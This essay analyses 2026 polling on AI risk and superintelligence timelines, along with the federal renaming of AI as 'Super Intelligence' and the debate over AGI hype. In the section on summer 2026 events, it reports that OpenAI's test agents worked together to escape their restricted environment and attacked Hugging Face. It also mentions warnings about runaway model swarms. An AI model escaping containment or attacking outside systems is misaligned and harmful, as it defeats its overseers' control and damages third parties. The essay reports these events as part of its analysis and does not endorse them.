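On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an executive order, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), that tells federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents. Agencies needn't alter older ones. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the order confirms the change. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* includes the order's full text and describes the change as an attempt to improve the technology's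 image as public opinion turned against it.

MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* reports that Trump wanted the new name because "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. The fact sheet gives a different reason, that the new name "conveys the true capabilities of the technologies being developed today".

Trump's order doesn't require a system to be more capable to be called "Super Intelligence". According to Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*, the term now covers whatever federal law already called artificial intelligence, meaning a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that people set. An email spam filter probably qualifies. Trump gave his science adviser 60 days to propose a legal definition, which could be narrower.

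On the same day, six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and others attended without signing, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. The companies promised internal controls, a team to check the controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee it all. Axios' *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The accord isn't legally enforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding".

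These promises are about models that companies are already training and selling. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes, for example, controls that should stop a model from hacking into other systems without authorisation. The agreement's title nevertheless uses the word "superintelligence", which for decades meant a machine that didn't exist yet.

When a government calls existing technology "superintelligence", it becomes harder to ask the public when superintelligence will arrive. Suppose a pollster asks 100 people without defining the word. After the government's use of the word catches on, 40 of them start answering "it's already here", because they think of the technology they already use.

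| Answer | Before the new name | After |
|---|---|---|
| Already here | 0 | 40 |
| 2035 | 20 | 12 |
| 2050 | 40 | 24 |
| 2090 | 40 | 24 |
| Median | 2050 | 2035 |

The median moves fifteen years closer even though nobody has changed their mind about what machines will be able to do. A pollster can avoid this problem by describing an ability, such as making a Nobel-level discovery, instead of using the word.

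The name could also make warnings about superintelligence less convincing. On the day of the order, Trump launched America.gov, a website where people can ask about government services, and the White House used the new term to describe it. MeriTalk reports that the site should handle passport renewals later in the year. People who have used "super intelligence" to renew a passport may find it hard to believe that superintelligence could wipe out humanity. Nobody seems to have surveyed people about the new name yet, so both effects are guesses.

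Journalists blurred the line between existing AI and AGI before Trump did. Nieman Lab's *“AI” discourse as misinformation* criticizes them for using "AI" to mean both the chatbots people use and an imagined AGI drawn more from fiction. Agencies that follow Trump's order will now blur the line in much the same way, but with a stronger word.

### Is "soon" a sales pitch?

Fortune reported in March 2025 that many AI researchers regard company leaders' talk of imminent AGI as marketing spin. The leaders have a clear motive, since such predictions help justify hundreds of billions of dollars in spending. AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, says that talk of AGI lends AI "a veneer of inevitability" and gives governments an excuse to do nothing. *Insidious Imaginaries* (Grba, 2025) also blames journalists for spreading the speculation through eager coverage.

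Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, tries to explain how hype about artificial general intelligence survives disappointment. The paper distinguishes ordinary hype, which fades when a product disappoints, from "deep hype", which promises to transform civilisation at some vague later time, so nobody can check the promise now and funding continues.

In a September 2024 essay, *The Intelligence Age*, Altman wrote that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away. If "a few" means two to five, that is between early 2030 and mid-2038, though he added that it might take longer. According to Fortune, Amodei has said that AGI could come "as early as 2026". His forecast names a year, but because of the words "could" and "as early as", a later arrival would not prove him wrong.

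Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, compares Altman's essay with *Machines of Loving Grace*, which Amodei published a few weeks later, and finds four shared techniques. Both men say they are not prophets but still make prophecies, present AGI as the next stage of history, admit risks within a hopeful story, and make their own companies seem necessary without advertising them. Barkett argues that because the two are rivals with different attitudes to risk, the similarity comes partly from their companies' position. This is plausible, but two essays are a small sample, and both men may write as though AGI is coming because they believe it. Barkett also accepts that a close reading can't show whether readers were persuaded.

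Rival companies gave similar dates for AGI until recently, but by 2026 their dates had diverged, according to *Do You Feel the AGI Yet?*. Hassabis thought AGI might take another decade, while Altman said it had "kind of" gone "whooshing by". Investors may therefore not be the whole explanation, since we might expect their influence to lead rivals to similar dates. Each leader may be picking the date that suits his own company, but that theory explains little because it would fit any date.

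Defenders of the warnings reply that people with nothing to sell also make them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) makes this point about the extinction statement, which many people outside the industry signed. Their signatures are good evidence that worry about extinction isn't just marketing, but they aren't evidence about the timing of advanced AI, because the statement gives no date.

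Outsiders' forecasts have moved towards the companies' dates, but most are still later than those of the boldest executives. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that expert forecasts have moved from the middle of the century towards the near term over five years. That includes the 13-year shift, to 2047, in the survey of AI researchers. Prediction markets and models based on computing power now centre on the 2030s. These forecasts aren't perfectly independent of the companies, since researchers read the same headlines as everyone else and some work for the companies.

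The other reply is that AI has often progressed faster than forecast. In the contest described earlier, professional forecasters underestimated progress on difficult tests two years in a row, and AI experts underestimated it more. If the experts had believed the hype, we would expect them to have overestimated progress.

Forecasts about how fast AI will change everyday life, such as the 2026 date in one of Menon and Zhang's texts, have a worse record. AI researchers also expect the full automation of work to come decades after machines can beat people at every task. A journalist who quotes an executive's date could ask whether it refers to AI's abilities or to its effects on everyday life.

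## Public opinion before and after major warnings and AI incidents

Journalists, campaigners and company leaders have been telling the public about advanced AI since ChatGPT appeared at the end of 2022. Repeated poll questions can show whether people's answers have changed since then, but most of these questions are about worry or regulation. Apparently only one, which Morning Consult asked in August and September 2026, was about what AI would be able to do by a fixed year.

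### Naming AI without a prompt

Since December 2022, the Existential Risk Observatory, the non-profit behind the first before-and-after studies, has repeatedly asked people an open-ended question about the three most likely causes of human extinction in the next 100 years. It counts people as aware of the risk from AI if they name "AI", "robots" or "computers", but not if they only name "technology". It recruits about 300 Americans at a time through Prolific.

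| Survey | Share naming AI | Rise since the last survey (points) | Standard error of the rise (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% | | |
| April 2023 | 12% | 5 | 2.4 |
| April 2024 | 15% | 3 | 2.8 |
| December 2025 | 24% | 9 | 3.2 |
| August 2026 | 34% | 10 | 3.7 |

The standard error is how much a figure would typically vary by chance if the Observatory repeated the survey with different people. For a share *p* of *n* people it is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which gives 2.5 points for the 24 per cent and 2.7 for the 34 per cent. The standard error of the difference is √(2.5² + 2.7²), or 3.7. The 10-point rise is 2.7 times that, and chance alone would produce a gap that large only about once in 150 tries. Awareness among Prolific's users therefore very probably rose in 2026, though the true rise could be anything from 3 to 17 points.

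The Observatory also announced that "the curve is steepening", which is harder to support. The share rose by 1.25 points a month between the last two surveys, compared with 0.45 a month over the twenty months before. The difference of 0.8 points has a standard error of about 0.56, so it could easily be due to chance. The Observatory itself calls this conclusion speculative in its post, because there are so few surveys to compare.

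The standard error also treats Prolific's users as a random draw from the population, but they signed up to answer surveys for money. They spend a lot of time online, where they are likely to see news about AI. Some may paste the question into a chatbot, whose list of extinction risks would probably include AI. Respondents were much less likely to do this in December 2022. Otto wrote of the December 2025 survey that not every participant takes the questions seriously and that some contradict themselves. He didn't think the 24 per cent figure meant much by itself, and the Observatory says the same of the 34 per cent figure.

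If Prolific's users were always ten points more aware than other Americans, the Observatory's estimates would be ten points too high, but the trend would still be right. The trend is wrong only if that gap has grown, for instance because Prolific's users took up chatbots faster.

A random panel avoids some of this because the pollster chooses whom to ask. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) explains how Pew, an American polling organisation, posts invitations to randomly chosen household addresses and pays the people who join to answer regular surveys. In one week of September 2026, 86 per cent of the members it approached took part, but the response rate was 3 per cent after allowing for everyone who ignored the first invitation or later dropped out. Pew's panellists are therefore also unusually willing to answer surveys.

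The question is also limited because it allows only three answers. Someone who listed nuclear war, a pandemic and climate change in December 2022, with Covid still fresh, may have thought AI was the fourth most likely cause. If she has since stopped worrying about pandemics, she would now list AI even though she thinks it no more dangerous than before.

The 100-year limit mixes up how likely people think a catastrophe is with when they expect it. Someone who has read widely on the subject and believes that superintelligence will kill everyone in about 2150 would have no reason to name AI as a threat within the next 100 years, so the Observatory would count them as unaware. If a lecture persuaded them that the date was really 2100, they would start naming AI, and the Observatory would record a rise in awareness even though only their expected date had changed. Someone who has known about the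 singularity for years but hardly worries about it would also count as unaware.

### Worry about AI in daily life

Pew Research Center (2026) has asked Americans since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The share who were more concerned rose from 38 per cent in December 2022 to 52 per cent in the summer of 2023. It has hardly moved since, at 51 per cent in 2024, 50 per cent in June 2025 and 52 per cent in June 2026. Unlike Pew's figure, the share naming AI as an extinction risk nearly tripled from 2023 to 2026.

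The difference may come from the questions. Pew asks which of two feelings is stronger, so someone whose mild worry about fake photographs has grown into a serious fear of human extinction would give the same answer both times. Only the Observatory's count would reflect that change. The Observatory's users also differ from Pew's panel, and we can't tell from these figures which explanation matters more.

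Pew found that the share of Americans who thought AI would lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years rose from 64 per cent in August 2024 to 71 per cent in June 2026.

Fox News polling comes closer to measuring expectations about timing. In 2023, 43 per cent of voters thought AI would change the way we live "a lot" in the next few years. Fox asked again between 28 February and 2 March 2026, in a poll of 1,004 registered voters, and 53 per cent thought so. The ten-point rise is well beyond what chance would explain, unless the 2023 sample was very small.

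But "the next few years" covered different years each time. Suppose a voter takes the phrase to mean three years and expects AI to transform life in 2028. In 2023 she would have said it wouldn't change much, and in 2026 she would say "a lot", even though she still expects the change in 2028. The share saying "a lot" would therefore climb as people's expected dates came within range, even if nobody changed their date. A question that names a year doesn't have this problem.

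The best evidence on how individuals' views changed comes from the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania, which surveyed the same people twice. It interviewed 1,241 adults in February and March 2026 and again between 16 June and 19 July (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The share expecting AI to have a negative impact on the country over the next ten years was 42 per cent in the first survey and 39 per cent in the second. Among those interviewed twice, the share fell by 1.4 points (95 per cent confidence interval from a fall of 5.1 to a rise of 2.3), so there was no detectable change.

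Opposition to building data centres nearby, by contrast, rose by 12.5 points among the same people in those four months. People can turn against a data centre near their homes without changing their minds about AI.

An average can stay flat while many people change their answers in opposite directions. The correlation between people's first and second answers about AI's impact on the country was 0.64, where 1 would mean that everyone kept the same place relative to everyone else. Either some people became gloomier and others more hopeful, or many answered rather carelessly. Opposite changes could also have occurred while Pew's figure stayed at 52 per cent.

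People also want regulation for reasons other than fear. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026) reported that, among first-round interviewees who expected AI's impact to be very positive, 43 per cent still thought the government had done too little to regulate it.

### A break-in, a resignation and a call to slow down

All these interviews were over, or nearly over, when the events of summer 2026 began. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing worked together to escape their restricted environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Neither company knew at first, according to *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

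Talk of slowing down had already started. In August, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote that he agreed in some respects with a movement called "Pacing the Frontier", according to TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says people think governments are using AI*. He thought controls on the leading laboratories would slow them down while the rest of the industry caught up.

Early in September a researcher at Anthropic resigned publicly, fearing that AI might be on a path to wipe out humanity. Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic scientist, put the chance of that happening within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. Other current and former employees gave similar warnings. According to Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026), these warnings prompted Amodei to write a post in favour of slowing the development of new models, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed with him. Altman also said OpenAI would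 not sell shares to the public in 2026 because of safety questions, according to *Politico*, a report in the Russian newspaper Kommersant.

Unlike the 2023 extinction statement, some of these warnings gave a time frame. Kommersant reports Amodei's fear that a "swarm" of runaway models could take over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months, but this forecast is about rogue software, not superintelligence. Hubinger's warning implies more about when superintelligence might arrive. If only superintelligence could wipe out humanity, anyone who accepts his figure must also accept at least a 10 per cent chance that superintelligence will arrive by 2036. Ruth puts the chance at 4.5 per cent by 2040.

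### What pollsters found that autumn

In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults over the four days to 20 September, 69 per cent said they had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown. People tend to overstate how closely they follow the news, but even half would be a lot for a story about technology policy.

The share who saw AI's impact on society as negative rose from 36 per cent in August to 39 per cent, the most Reuters/Ipsos had found since it first put the question in March. If the August sample was about the same size, the standard error of that rise is 1.9 points, so the three-point rise could well be sampling error. The share could have risen much further, because only 11 per cent saw a positive impact and the other half were unsure or didn't answer. A great many people had apparently heard the warnings, but hardly any had changed their view of AI's impact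 on society.

However, the question was about AI's impact now, so someone badly frightened by warnings about the future, such as Hubinger's, could still have been unsure whether chatbots had done any harm so far.

Polls about the future found a lot of fear. Public First surveyed 2,064 adults for *Politico* between 13 and 15 September, and 63 per cent saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. Seventeen per cent thought this almost certain, 20 per cent saw a significant risk and 26 per cent a moderate one. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), on a YouGov poll of 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September, reported that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and even more worried that people would use the models to harm others. Very few wanted to stop AI altogether, since most thought the country had to develop it, and faster than China.

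Public First's 63 per cent comes from a single poll, taken the week the warnings were in the headlines. Without an earlier answer to the same question, nobody can say how much of the fear was new or due to the warnings. Six months earlier, 52 per cent of voters in the Fox poll were already extremely or very concerned that AI would eventually take control of humans.

The wording of the questions also made more difference than any event seems to have done. Three pollsters asked about the pace of AI within a few weeks of one another:

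| Pollster | Wanted less speed | Did not | Unsure or no answer | Share wanting less speed, leaving out the unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public First | 48% (pause development) | 31% | 22% | 61% |
| Reuters/Ipsos | 55% (slowing down would be good) | 13% | 32% | 81% |
| AP-NORC | 64% (development is too fast) | 35% | 1% | 65% |

The AP-NORC figures, which the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* reported in October, show the highest support for slowing AI development. If undecided respondents are excluded, support is by far the highest in the Reuters/Ipsos poll, probably because its alternative was to call a slowdown "a bad thing", a stronger statement than saying the present pace is about right. Depending on the poll and whether undecided respondents are counted, a campaigner could accurately report that half or four-fifths of the country wants to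 slow AI down.

Calling AI progress "too fast" is also mostly a judgment about the pace rather than a belief about when superintelligence will arrive. Kelly Opp, a 62-year-old Republican in Albuquerque, told the Associated Press that AI "progresses fast on its own" once the ball is rolling, and that the speed doesn't really bother her. She expects rapid progress but presumably wouldn't call it too fast. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, worries most about self-driving lorries taking his job, and less about a scenario like *The Terminator*. He could want AI to slow down even if he expects superintelligence never to arrive.

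### The one repeated question with a year in it

Morning Consult's August survey for Sacher and colleagues compared the public with Anthropic's staff. Morning Consult put the same questions to 7,613 US adults between 17 and 24 September, according to the Korean summary *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구*. The share expecting AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 rose from 39 per cent in August to 44 per cent in September.

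The two figures are comparable because the company, wording and year were the same, and both exclude people who answered "don't know". Morning Consult weighted the August respondents by age, sex, race, education, region and income, and presumably drew the September respondents from the same panel.

Only half of the August sample was asked about 2030, so the 39 per cent is based on roughly 4,500 people, excluding those who answered "don't know". If Morning Consult divided the September sample in the same way, the 44 per cent is based on about 3,200. The standard error of the rise is then about 1.1 points, or perhaps 1.5 after allowing for weighting, and the five-point rise is more than three times even the larger figure.

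The five-point change was the largest on any item, so some of it may be luck, though probably not all. Among thirty items on which opinion hadn't really changed, the largest measured change would typically be about 3.5 points.

A change in the share of people answering "don't know" could also account for almost all of the rise. Suppose that share on the Nobel question went from 12 per cent in August to 21 per cent in September, the two ends of the range given earlier. Then the share of all adults expecting a Nobel-level ability would have been 34 per cent in August (0.39 × 0.88) and 35 per cent in September (0.44 × 0.79). This probably isn't what happened, because it would be strange for so many people to become unsure in a month when AI was constantly in the news. Publishing the don't-know figures for both months would settle the question.

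If people's dates followed a bell curve with the 20-year standard deviation assumed earlier for Menon and Zhang's experiment, a five-point change in a month would require everyone to bring their date forward by only about two and a half years. Other answers moved less. People came to expect cleverer machines by 2030, but their expectations for the economy barely changed. The US growth rate for 2030 implied by the median person's answers rose from 5.4 to 5.6 per cent.

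### Why nobody can say what caused the changes

Putting the events and the surveys in order rules out some explanations.

| 2026 | What happened | What pollsters measured |
|---|---|---|
| June | | 52% more concerned than excited (Pew Research Center) |
| July | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | The second round of interviews by the Annenberg Public Policy Center ends on 19 July |
| August | Amodei partly agrees with calls to slow down | 34% name AI as an extinction risk (Existential Risk Observatory); 36% see a negative impact (Reuters/Ipsos); 39% expect a Nobel-level ability by 2030 (Morning Consult) |
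| Early to mid-September | Anthropic researcher resigns, colleagues give warnings, Amodei calls for a slowdown | 63% see at least a moderate risk to humanity (Public First) |
| 17–24 September | | 39% see a negative impact (Reuters/Ipsos); 44% expect a Nobel-level ability by 2030 (Morning Consult) |

The Observatory's 34 per cent predates the September warnings, so they can't have influenced it. The break-in was probably public when Morning Consult did its August interviews, so it can explain the rise in the Nobel figure only if the news took some weeks to affect opinion. The September warnings are therefore the more natural explanation for the rise, but AI also kept improving between the two surveys.

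The surveys can't separate the effects of improving AI, the break-in and the warnings, because they measure only the total five-point rise. The causes also influenced one another. Weaker agents couldn't have escaped the test, the break-in gave the warnings much of their force, and journalists covered all of it together. The Observatory suggests that the rise it measured came from faster progress, what it calls the "rogue AI summer", and the media attention. That's a sensible guess, but it includes every candidate cause without estimating how much each contributed.

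The September survey offers weak evidence that people didn't raise their forecasts simply because they had noticed better AI. Morning Consult also asked what AI could already do, and none of those ratings can have moved by as much as the Nobel figure. If people had raised their forecasts because they had seen better systems, their ratings of today's AI should have gone up too. However, they might have seen progress in one kind of task and expected it to spread to others.

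It is also unclear what caused Pew's 14-point jump in concern between December 2022 and summer 2023, the largest change in any of these series. GPT-4, the pause letter and the extinction statement all appeared in those months, and ChatGPT was only two weeks old when Pew did the first survey. Any of these could have alarmed people.

Search data show what people looked up from week to week, whereas Pew's surveys were more than seven months apart. Trippenbach and colleagues found that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low after the pause letter, the extinction statement and the British government's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until they surged after the Adam Raine story in late August 2025. So searches do rise when a story grips people, and the 2023 warnings don't seem to have done that.

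But concern rose sharply in the same year without a matching rise in searches, so low search figures don't mean that people weren't paying attention. Someone who has just read a front-page article on extinction may feel she has learned enough. She might also search for "will AI kill us" or ask a chatbot, and a count of searches for "AI extinction" would miss both. Search counts are a better guide to whether people want to know more than to what they believe, and they can't be used to tell when anyone expects superintelligence.

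### A survey that could separate them

To measure how an event changed public expectations of when superintelligence will arrive, researchers need answers from just before and just after it, on a question that names a year. They can't schedule a survey for just before an unexpected event, but if a panel answers in small random batches every week, one batch will always have finished shortly before it.

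The Annenberg survey interviewed 652 people between 16 and 28 June and another 668 between 7 and 19 July, so any big news in the gap should have made the second group answer differently from the first. But groups of that size are too small for most purposes, because they give a four-in-five chance of detecting a change only if it is about ten points or more. Two weekly surveys of 5,193 people each, the size of Pew's September survey, would lower that threshold to about three points.

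Surveying the same people both times would be better still. In the Annenberg panel, tracking individuals gave confidence intervals about a quarter narrower than comparing the two full samples. Surveying the same people also avoids the problem that late respondents may be busier or more reluctant than those who answer on the first day.

The event should be unforeseen because people adjust to an expected one in advance, as some viewers of *The Day After* may have done. The public had no advance notice of OpenAI's break-in.

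Studying one surprise wouldn't be enough, because experts start giving warnings within days of a serious incident. The researcher would need events of different kinds: a resignation with no related incident, an incident that nobody in the industry comments on, and a much better model released with little publicity. With enough of these, the researcher could start to separate the effects of warnings, incidents and better models. A year of weekly surveys would probably catch a few of each, if other years are like 2026.

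A quicker method is to put an experiment inside the survey. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 31 per cent of respondents did not say they were following the calls for a slowdown. Right after the next incident, a researcher could find people who haven't heard about it and randomly assign them to read a plain account of the incident, an expert's warning that doesn't mention it, or nothing. All three groups would then estimate the chance that AI will be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030.

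In a panel of 5,193 people, 31 per cent is about 1,600, or a little over 530 in each group. With yes-or-no answers, the researcher would have a good chance of detecting a difference of about eight points, or six or seven by using each person's earlier answers. The Nobel figure rose by only five points in total, so the researcher would have to repeat the experiment after at least one more incident and combine the results. People who miss such a big story may also care less about AI than most, so the texts might affect them differently from keen followers of the news. The texts would have to be ready almost immediately, because by 20 September, less than three weeks after the resignation, only about three in ten people hadn't followed the story.
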